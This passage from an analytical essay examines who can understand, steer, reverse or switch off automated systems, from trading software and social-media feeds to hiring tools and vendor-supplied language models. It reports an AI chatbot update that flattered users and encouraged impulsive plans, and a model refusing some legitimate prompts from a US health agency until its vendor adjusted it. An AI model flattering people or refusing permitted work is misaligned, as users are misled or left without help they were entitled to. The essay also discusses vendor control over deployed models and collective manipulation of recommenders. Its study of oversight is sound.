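Disconnecting the system would still not have undone the trades already made, because the other party to each trade was entitled to hold Knight to it. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight had to sell the remaining shares at a loss, and within days it needed a $400 million rescue from investors.

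### The trading safeguards that followed

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the market access rule. The rule had required brokers to control the risks of automated trading since July 2011, more than a year before the accident. Knight's compliance staff had checked mainly that existing controls worked as intended, and concluded that the firm met the rule. They hadn't considered what would happen if the order program itself malfunctioned.

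The settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including firm-wide limits that automatically block new orders once the firm has too much money at risk. Such limits can work without anyone having to notice a problem or decide to act. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were building up, but no program enforced it. The firm's unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit could have blocked new orders almost at once. It might also have blocked some legitimate trades.

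Regulators later added market-wide safeguards. In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and clearing houses to test their backup systems with important members at least once a year. Since January 2018, EU rules have required algorithmic trading firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders, though neither this nor backup testing would reverse a completed trade.

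A platform could copy the automatic limit for harms it can measure in seconds, such as a sudden rise in posts that its own filters should have blocked. A fast switch would do little to prevent a slow change in readers' beliefs, because most of the change would have happened before anyone had measured it.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update caused GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, to flatter people and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

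According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

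The faulty version was in use for about four days, from the end of the release to the end of the rollback. Noticing the problem took about two of those days. An instant rollback would have saved only the last day, and the change to the system prompt had already reduced the harm that day.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. But the controlled experiments looked good and the company had no specific test for flattery, so it released the model. It could have avoided the episode by following the testers' judgement. OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a release even when the measurements are favourable. This is a sensible change, though it will sometimes delay a good update because a tester's hunch was wrong.

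OpenAI could restore the old model, but it could not give someone back a job they had quit on the faulty model's advice. A rollback usually leaves such effects in place. The problem may also recur in the next version if engineers train it on people's reactions to the faulty one, so they also need to find those records and decide whether to exclude them.

### Effects that outlast the system

When an automated decision is reversed, money is usually the easiest thing to give back. In 2020 the Australian government promised to refund about A$720 million that it had collected through Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts from people's average income. A refund can return the money, but it can't undo the years someone may have spent worrying about a debt they didn't owe.

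Beliefs appear to be harder to restore. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 X users to the For You feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to For You made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Among people who had been using For You, switching to the chronological feed had no significant effect on either view.

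This is only indirect evidence that the effects last, because no participant went through both switches. The quarter of participants who had been using the chronological feed may have been easier to influence. But Gauthier and colleagues also found a plausible reason the effects would last. The For You feed led people to follow conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following such accounts, so the activists' posts stayed in their chronological feeds.

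X could test this cause by showing some users which accounts they had found through For You, offering to unfollow them all at once, and checking whether those users' political views moved back. If they did, engineers would have a way to reverse part of the effect. Someone would still have to decide whether X should try to change people's views back, and many would reasonably object.

### What it costs to do without ranking

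The obvious fallback for a ranked feed is a chronological one. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. These users spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. Their political knowledge and polarization did not change significantly.

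A chronological feed is also a way of choosing posts. In this experiment, it showed people more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. An owner who turns off ranking during an emergency caused by false reports could therefore spread more of them.

The drop in engagement looks smaller in newer work on X. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, switching from the For You feed to the chronological feed lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. But they measured engagement by asking people about their use of X, which is less precise than Facebook's records of time spent.

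In all these experiments, most other people kept their ranked feeds. Milli and colleagues point out that the Facebook and Instagram study can't show how ranking changes what people post. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates moving everyone to a chronological feed. Users retweeted 1.5 fewer posts each on average, but engagement rose in 33% of runs, and whether it rose depended mostly on the month. The simulation showed people only leading accounts they had already retweeted, so it leaves out anything they might have discovered for themselves.

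These results suggest that Facebook and X could manage without ranking for a while. They can fall back on showing posts from the people each user follows. A video app whose users mostly watch strangers would have much less to show, and a welfare agency that has dismissed its clerks may have no fallback. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but find it increasingly hard to do so because it no longer has a workable alternative.

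### Closing a system for good

Some owners stop a system permanently. The American property website Zillow began buying homes in 2018, using pricing software to help decide what to offer. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032. It stopped making new offers in October, and on 2 November it announced it would close the business. It had reduced the stated value of its homes by $304 million, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company expected.

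Zillow could stop making offers at once, but it still had thousands of homes to sell and contracts to buy thousands more. The closure ran well into 2022, and about a quarter of the staff lost their jobs. It is good evidence that an owner can shut down an expensive automated business, but weaker evidence that an owner would be willing to, since the business was losing money and Zillow's website could carry on without it. An owner whose system makes money while harming other people faces a very different choice.

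OpenAI's attempts to withdraw GPT-4o show that users can also make a shutdown difficult. The company removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, it reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses posts in which users complained about losing a working partner and the right to choose their own tools.

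OpenAI then spent months on the replacement. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that newer models had better personalities and more settings for warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand, because only paying users could choose GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, after about two weeks' notice, and this time did not bring it back.

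Users continued to protest the withdrawal of GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026, though one person could write many of them. In October 2026, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported that a campaigner was asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights so that people could run it without the company. Outside developers can still use some versions until 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), and a vendor's power to withdraw a model affects them too.

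OpenAI was technically able to remove GPT-4o in August 2025. By the following February, it had improved the alternatives and most people had moved to them, so removing GPT-4o was much less disruptive. An owner can often make it practical to switch a system off by preparing an alternative for its users.

### Meta's limit on lost revenue

In November 2025 Reuters reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, limited how much its staff's actions could cost the company. The report, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, draws on internal documents about scam advertising. Meta's automated advertising system runs auctions for space in people's feeds, estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and bans those whose estimated likelihood is at least 95%.

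According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge described such limits as "specific revenue guardrails." The limit included revenue lost when the team blocked honest advertisers by mistake.

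Another document estimated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried a higher legal risk. Even if the team had spent its whole allowance on these ads, it could have removed only about 4% of them by value.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He said the documents gave a selective view that distorted Meta's approach to fraud. He also said the company fought scams aggressively and had reduced users' reports of scam ads by 58% over 18 months.

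A second Reuters report, from December 2025, suggests that Meta could do more when it chose to. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned advertisements from 19% to 9%. According to a document from late 2024, Meta asked the team to pause after a change of strategy and a "follow-up from Zuck". By mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

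If the 0.15% figure worked as a limit, it is a rare written example of the cost at which a firm would stop acting. It also helps put the cost of switching off ranking in perspective. Meta's revenue was about $500 million a day. If revenue fell in line with time spent, by 10–20%, a chronological feed would cost Meta $50–100 million a day, and the total would reach $135 million within three days. This estimate is rough because the experiment took place in 2020 and revenue may not fall in proportion to time spent.

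### Whether a switch too costly to use is still control

The cost of switching a system off arguably makes no difference to whether its owner controls it. Someone who stays in a well-paid job for the salary is still able to leave. An owner who keeps a harmful feed running because stopping it would cost $100 million a day has also made a choice. If we said she lacked control, she would have a better excuse the more profitable the harm became.

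An off switch that nobody will ever use doesn't protect the people it is meant to protect. Sometimes the consequences of ordering a shutdown also make it impossible. If a board would dismiss an executive before her order took effect, she can't switch the system off, however willing she is. The consequences can also be a good reason to refuse. For example, an official might refuse to shut down a faulty benefits system out of concern for the two million families who would go unpaid.

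Guidance control and Wood's limits set in advance don't require an off switch, so the cost of using one matters only under the other standards, and these give different answers. An owner has regulative control if her order to switch the system off would succeed, even if it would be very expensive, so she shares responsibility for leaving the system on. But if evidence of harm to readers grows and the feed never changes because every remedy costs too much, the system fails the tracking condition, at least if the harm outweighs the cost. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, an owner who would like fewer scams but never spends what it would take to reduce them doesn't control the number of scams. She has standby control only over harms serious enough to make her act.

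The ability to switch a system off should therefore count for more than the willingness to do so when deciding whom to blame, but both matter equally when deciding whether the public is safe. An owner might be willing to stop a feed that caused riots but not one that made a million teenagers slightly more anxious. She controls the first outcome but not the second, so it would be misleading to say only that she has an off switch.

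An owner is also partly responsible if she can't afford to switch her system off because she dismissed everyone who could do the work by hand and cancelled shutdown rehearsals. Regulators could ask her to record in advance how much harm would make her stop the system and how much revenue she would give up to do so. She might not keep to these figures in a crisis, but others could see if she didn't.

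### What owners and engineers hold

Engineers hold most of the power to restore an earlier version. They decide whether to keep it and how quickly they can restore it, and their monitoring largely determines how soon anyone notices a fault. They can often stop a small test themselves, but switching off a whole ranking system usually needs approval from above. A limit like Meta's restricts the staff who work under it, but an owner can change it.

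The owner of an automated system can order a shutdown and pay for a fallback. X already runs a chronological feed, so its owner, Elon Musk, could probably have ranking switched off and users would still see posts. It is much harder to tell whether he would accept the loss.

Neither engineers nor owners have much power to reverse the effects a feed has already had on people. Engineers can restore a deleted post or a suspended account, and an owner can pay compensation, but no one at X has shown that they can undo a change in a reader's political opinions.

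## Checking what users can steer

A user may be able to change what a ranking model shows her, even though she can't change its weights or restore last month's version. We can test this by choosing something she wants, such as fewer videos about dieting, and checking whether any of her controls can achieve it, how much work it takes, and whether the change lasts while she uses the feed normally.

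The six powers are much weaker for her. She can understand a little of the system if the platform lists the interests it has inferred about her. She can try a control, but without a comparison group she can't tell whether dieting videos became rarer because she pressed a button or because interest in dieting fell after January. The platform chooses the objective, unless it offers several rankings. She can intervene through buttons and topic settings, reverse some of what the model has learned about her by resetting it, and switch the ranking off for herself by choosing another feed or leaving.

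### The controls of late 2026

Most of the newer controls let people choose topics. Instagram's Your Algorithm panel lists the interests the system has assigned to a user and lets her add or remove some. She can also watch sample videos for each topic, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*. Instagram extended the panel from its short videos to its main feed in June 2026, but users can't use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Instagram tested more controls that month, but they still left out some of users' biggest requests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*).

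On 13 October 2026 Facebook began letting people describe in their own words what they want to see. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that this works in the main feed and short videos, and that the system responds immediately. It may ask follow-up questions when someone marks a post "Not interested". But Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, notes that Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals. Users don't learn how much their instructions count.

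| Control | What a user can change | How long it lasts | What the platform still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram's Your Algorithm | Topics she sees more or less of | Open-ended, though later behaviour may weaken it | How many posts come from accounts she follows |
| Facebook's plain-language requests | Topics, in her own words | Open-ended, though later behaviour may weaken it | How much the request counts |
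| Threads' "Dear Algo" | Topics, in a public post | Three days | How to interpret the request |
| TikTok's topic settings | How often a topic appears | Open-ended, though later behaviour may weaken it | Whether the topic still appears at all |
| Instagram's reset | Clears her learned recommendations | Personalisation starts again as she uses the app | What to show her in the meantime |

The three-day limit on Threads suits temporary requests, such as asking for more posts during a basketball game, an example from PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. It works badly for someone recovering from an eating disorder, who would have to repeat their request in public every three days.

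Trattner describes someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but her feed keeps showing her posts about the illness. A reset would also erase her useful preferences, and the system may later relearn the interest she removed. He proposes that a pause on a topic should last for its stated period even if she reads a related article. This seems right, provided she can see how the system interpreted her request, since a ban on "disaster videos" might otherwise hide a flood warning.

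### Audits of the buttons

Researchers have tested older controls more thoroughly. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a Mozilla Foundation study of YouTube, used data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. When someone pressed it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons, chosen at random for each user. Engadget reports that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, compared with 29% for removing a video from the watch history, 12% for "Dislike" and 11% for "Not interested".

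*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) tested ways to remove a topic from YouTube's recommendations, using 140 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one political or religious topic, then made 40 attempts to remove the topic with a single method. The "Not interested" button worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage. It also reduced recommendations from similar channels that the account had never rejected. None of the methods had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a video that was playing.

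The two studies measured different things, and the automated accounts were far more consistent than people. They only rejected the topic, while Mozilla's volunteers could reject a video and then watch a similar one. The 88% figure is what the button can do for a very persistent user, and Mozilla's figure is probably closer to what most people experience.

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared TikTok accounts with the same viewing history. They trained an account to like a topic, then copied its history to new accounts by replaying the data the app had sent. In a first test on cooking, accounts that kept watching cooking videos were shown them 30.5% of the time, compared with 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". The last figure is close to what an account with no such history would get.

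They then ran 15 experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button worked better than skipping in ten and about equally well in five. Some accounts then started watching the topic again. In 11 of the 15 experiments, accounts that had only skipped videos before got significantly more of the topic after this change than accounts that kept rejecting it. For accounts that had used the button, this happened in 5.

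Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed her mind, in which case the feed should show her more of them. A recovering gambler may want her earlier instruction to hold even if she starts watching gambling videos again. The system can't distinguish these cases from viewing alone, which is a good reason to let users set exclusions that stay fixed whatever they watch. But the test accounts watched every video on the topic, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after a single lapse.

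A control also helps only users who find it. TikTok puts "Not Interested" in the share menu or behind a long press. In Liu and colleagues' survey of American adults, 44% didn't know that YouTube's button existed. Among those who knew of it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. If people with unwanted recommendations were as likely to know of the button as everyone surveyed, about 46% of them had pressed it at least once (0.56 × 0.83), whereas the test accounts had needed up to 40 rounds.

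These results may not last. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. Its results also depended on small choices, such as which topics the test accounts liked. Tests of buttons also can't show whether Facebook's typed requests work better.

### Whether any action would work

Sometimes nothing a user does can bring an item into her feed. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) calls an item "reachable" for a user if some action open to her, such as changing an old rating, would make the system recommend it. The share of unseen items she can reach is her "recourse". An item is "available" if at least one user can reach it.

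Imagine a system that describes each video by how much cooking and politics it contains, and each user by her interest in both:

score = cooking interest × cooking + politics interest × politics

It shows only the video with the highest score:

| Video | Cooking | Politics | Score if both interests are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Election debate | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Chess lesson | 0 | 0 | 0 |
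| Farm subsidies | 4 | 4 | 8 |

No user can get the video on farm subsidies ranked first, even one who cares about food policy more than anything else. The video comes closest when a user is equally interested in both subjects, but it still scores 8 against 10. If a user dislikes both subjects, her interests are negative and the chess lesson ranks first with a score of 0.

If the model had given the item 6 for each subject, it would score 12 and outscore the others for this user. But someone who can change only her interest in cooking, with her interest in politics stuck at zero, still couldn't reach it. The recipe would score higher if she liked cooking, and the chess lesson would if she didn't.

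On a chart, the first three videos form a triangle, and the farm video lies inside it at (4, 4) and outside it at (6, 6). Dean and colleagues prove more generally that when a system of this kind shows one item at a time, the available items are those at the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains every item.

They also examined models trained on 10 million film ratings. With the smallest model, which described each film by 16 numbers, their method could confirm availability for only about 60% of the 10,681 films when users had seen fewer than 100. With the largest models, which used 256 or 512 numbers per film, it could confirm availability for about 99%. The films that failed the test tended to be less popular, and a film that the system never recommends will have trouble becoming popular.

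The larger models require more work from users, however. The smallest model uses 16 numbers per film and the largest uses 512. If every film is available, a user can reach all of them by changing one rating for each of these numbers, provided the rated films differ enough and she can give any rating, however extreme. As with the dials in Kalman's test, ratings of very similar films add little.

Users who could react only to five new films had slightly more recourse if the system picked the films at random than if it picked films it predicted they would like. A feed that mainly shows people what they already like may therefore make it harder for them to steer elsewhere.

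These percentages don't apply to real feeds, which show many items and use more complicated models. But the same question applies to a refused loan. An applicant can pay off a credit card but can't change her age. If nothing she can do would change the refusal, explaining her score doesn't give her control over it.

### A feed without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data. Under Article 27, a platform with several ranking options must let users switch between them directly and easily.

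In September 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over how Facebook and Instagram let users choose a feed not based on profiling. The apps switched users back to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between sections. The Amsterdam District Court found that this caused "choice fatigue" and infringed users' autonomy (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). On 2 October the court ordered Meta to remember each Dutch user's choice and make the option easy to find.

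Meta argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It made them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though around 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March. On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order. Meta no longer contested in that appeal the finding that it had broken the law, though it still disagreed and planned to argue the point in separate proceedings. The court kept the penalty at €100,000 a day and raised the maximum from €5 million to €10 million, an amount Meta earns in roughly half an hour. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million.

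Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that Meta now seems to comply with every order. Checking this took months, partly because Meta released the changes in stages and showed different designs to different groups. Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. Fabbri warns that if Meta wins, Dutch users may go back to the version the rest of the EU has.

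Dutch users thus have a switch that works as long as the courts protect it. Fabbri leaves open how many people will use it. In August 2025, the European Commission sought outside experts to help it find out, among other things, how often users switch to feeds without profiling.

### Choosing someone else's ranking

Bluesky, a social network built on an open protocol, lets people pick from feeds that outside developers make. A developer's server selects and orders the posts, and Bluesky's app displays them. A reader could use one feed for scientific papers and another for friends' posts that few people have liked.

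Bluesky users have some power over the objective their feed serves, because they can choose among several feeds and switch within seconds. But they depend on each feed's developer, who may alter the ranking or stop paying for the server. Bluesky also decides which feeds new users see first.

The law may encourage other companies to offer such choices. *The Algorithm, Singular* (Hof, 2026) discusses a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice under which a service that uses an algorithm to control how content spreads can lose its legal protection as a host of users' posts. *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological* (Hof, 2026) reports that a German court later named Bluesky and Mastodon, another open network, as services that could keep this protection. Hof thinks the court misunderstood Bluesky's feeds but that its reasoning about user control could be useful. Courts should also ask how many people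 use the alternatives, because a platform that offers many feeds could still use its default to decide what nearly everyone sees.

### Leaving

Someone who closes her account switches off the ranking for herself, but she may lose touch with friends, customers or an audience. In a 2023 study of American college students, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that participants wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if others stayed. They would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, themselves included, give it up. Many people apparently stay on a service they would prefer not to exist, so its owner can't take their staying as approval.

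Habit can also make it harder to leave. In July 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that Meta had not adequately assessed how features such as highly personalised recommendations put people into "autopilot mode". A compulsive user may be unable to stop even when she has good reasons to, in which case being able to delete the app gives her much less control than it seems to.

One person leaving has almost no effect on the system, and the people who stay still vote, shop and argue partly based on what it shows them. Threatening to leave works better when many customers do it together, as OpenAI found when it first withdrew GPT-4o, but the owner still decides how to respond.

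### Steering together

Users shape a feed collectively, because its model learns from what they do. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a study of real TikTok users which found that 30–50% of the videos they saw were personalised, and that likes and follows had the largest effect. But people can together cause a result that none of them chose.

Suppose a million readers would all prefer fewer quarrels in their feeds, but each stops to read a quarrel when one appears. The model records each stop as a sign of interest. A reader who looks away barely changes the model's predictions for people like her, so she has little reason to make the effort. The readers' feeds then fill with more quarrels than any of them wanted.

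Organised users can do better. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner simulated fans who added a song at carefully chosen places in their playlists. Fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared equally often in the data. They had a goal and a reliable way to achieve it, which is control in Chin and colleagues' sense. But spammers can use the same method, so engineers have good reason to block it, and the fans couldn't prevent that.

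## Adding up control divided among vendors, integrators and deployers

A feed's owner, engineers and ranking model usually belong to one company, but many other automated decision systems combine the work of several. A vendor makes a model, an integrator builds it into a product, and a deployer uses the product on people. These firms sometimes control a system together although none controls it alone. In other cases nobody controls the system, even though each of the six powers belongs to one of the firms.

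### One hiring tool and three firms

Suppose a vendor sells access to a language model, and an integrator uses it to build a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100. The integrator writes the instructions that tell the model what to look for and sets a threshold of 70. A hospital invites nurses to an interview if they score at least 70. The three firms might hold these powers:

| Power | Vendor | Integrator | Hospital |
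|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Knows how it trained the model | Knows the instructions and the threshold | Knows the jobs, but sees only scores |
| Predicting effects | Can test the model on general tasks | Can test the tool on many employers' applications | Can compare scores with how new nurses perform |
| Choosing the objective | Decides what training rewards | Decides what earns a high score | Decides what kind of nurse it wants |
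| Intervening | Can change the model for every customer | Can change the instructions or the threshold | Can overrule a score |
| Reversing | Can bring back an old model | Can rescore old applications | Can invite a nurse it rejected |
| Switching off | Can withdraw the model | Can close the tool | Can stop using the scores |

Such a grid can easily overstate how much control each firm has. A firm should get credit for a power only if it can name someone who could use it this week.

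Any of the three firms can stop the tool on its own, but reversing its effects may take all of them. Suppose the instructions wrongly marked down nurses who had taken a career break. To find out who missed an interview as a result, the integrator has to rescore the applications with corrected instructions. The vendor has to keep the old model available so that only the instructions differ, and the hospital has to have a job to offer. If each firm does its part 90% of the time, independently of the others, a nurse who wrongly missed an interview gets one about 73% of the time (0.9³).

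The firms can also produce an objective that none of them chose. The hospital wants nurses who are good with patients, and the integrator tells the model to reward clear writing. If the vendor's training has led the model to treat fluent English as clear writing, the tool may reject an excellent nurse who learned English as an adult. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that such risks may not appear until someone uses the finished product, and that firms tend not to share what they know about risks, most likely for commercial reasons. The problem is older than language models. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996, one of which is that many people contribute to the same software.

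### Two conditions for joint control

Firms that each hold some of the power over a system jointly control an outcome if someone can get them to act together, by contract, order or persuasion, and if information about a problem reaches whoever can fix it, in time to make a difference.

Both conditions held in 2025, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic learned of the refusals and worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. The CDC knew which tasks it needed to do, and Anthropic knew how to change which prompts the model accepted.

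Even when organizations could easily act together to fix a fault, they may lack the information to notice it. Derek Mobley, an American job seeker, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and got none of them. He sued Workday for discrimination, and in 2024 a federal court let part of the case go ahead without deciding whether the software was biased. If the software was biased, Workday could presumably have corrected it for all its customers. But an employer that had turned Mobley down once had no reason to suspect a pattern, and Workday could have found one only by comparing results across employers.

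In their 2023 paper on algorithmic supply chains, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe an "accountability horizon", beyond which a firm can't see who else is involved or what they are doing. The hospital, for example, may deal only with the integrator and never learn which model reads its applications. Researchers often can't see much further, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that they have done relatively little to document which organisations depend on which. A deployer can at least ask its integrator to list every firm whose changes could alter a score and state how much notice each has to give.

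### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, understood each other's demands but could not agree. The Department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms banned using it for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

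The two sides exchanged emails and draft contract terms for three months. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but refused to drop these two. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without them, but he didn't. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Department would designate the company a supply chain risk. In March the Department told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

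Anthropic sued, and much of the argument was about who controlled a model that the Department was already using. MeriTalk quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying in April that "operational control" belonged to the president and the Department. The California court's ruling sets out what each side said Anthropic could do:

| Alleged power | The Department's account | Anthropic's account |
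|---|---|---|
| Restrict uses | The terms amounted to an "operational veto", and the Department would have to call Anthropic in real time to ask for exceptions | The two bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see the Department's prompts |
| Change the model | At first, that Anthropic could alter Claude during an operation; later, that it could hide harmful changes in a new version | Delivered models don't change, and a new one goes into use only after the Department has tested and approved it |
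| Switch it off | At first, that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation; the Department later stopped relying on this | Anthropic has no access to delivered models and can't shut them down |

The Department did not dispute Anthropic's evidence about delivered models, and eventually said real-time access was not its "true concern". Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't see them and the monitoring can't block anything, while the commercial version has safeguards that can sometimes block use. A vendor may therefore be able to intervene in one customer's use of a model but not in another's.

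Anthropic did have power over the next version of Claude, as every vendor does over customers who can't train a model themselves. Testing limits this power, but a model can pass its tests and still misbehave in a situation nobody tried. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box". Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, pointed out that many defence software vendors could slip unwanted changes into an update, so this was no reason to single out Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that her ruling gives too little weight to the operational uncertainty a vendor creates for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses.

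The courts have reached opposite results under two different laws. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation before her was illegal. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, two to one. The majority held that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent authorised uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work.

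On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

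The Department could stop using Claude, and Anthropic could refuse to supply new versions on the Department's terms. Each could block an agreement but not impose one, so they did not jointly control how the military would use future versions. Better information would probably not have settled the disagreement over the two bans, but it might have prevented some of what followed. Lin found that the Department's risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of the technology, which Anthropic could have corrected if the Department had told it the grounds for the designation beforehand.

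### How control moves without a decision by the deployer

Most deployers use a model that runs on its vendor's servers. Their integrator sends each request there, and the vendor can replace the model overnight. Baum and Laux describe the deployer's cycle of setting up, using and checking a system as taking place within the provider's longer cycle, which includes updates.

Suppose the scores of the hospital's applicants follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 12. Out of 1,000 applicants, about 200 reach the threshold of 70. If a model update lowers every score by 4 points, only about 120 do. About 80 nurses lose an interview, although nobody at the hospital or the integrator has changed anything.

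Updates can have much larger effects. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version was less likely to follow a prompt to reason step by step. An integrator's instructions can therefore stop working even if nobody edits them.

The hospital could detect many such changes with little effort by writing 100 fictional applications, having the tool score them every Monday, and looking for shifts larger than the usual variation. It could also ask the integrator to use a dated version of the model that the vendor promises not to change.

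Settings that let customers delay a vendor's updates may cover less than customers think. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Some customers had chosen to stay a version or two behind, but that setting applied only to the main program. The fault was in a separate content file, which CrowdStrike sent to them anyway.

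Vendors also retire dated versions, as OpenAI is doing with GPT-4o. When the vendor retires the hospital's model, the integrator has to choose another, and a score of 70 may then be harder or easier to get. If so, and nobody checks, the hospital will have changed its hiring standard without deciding to.

A change in the vendor's terms can have a similar effect. If the vendor began requiring a person to review every rejection, the hospital would need to pay reviewers or find another tool. Applicants might well be better off, but the vendor, rather than the hospital, would have decided to require the review.

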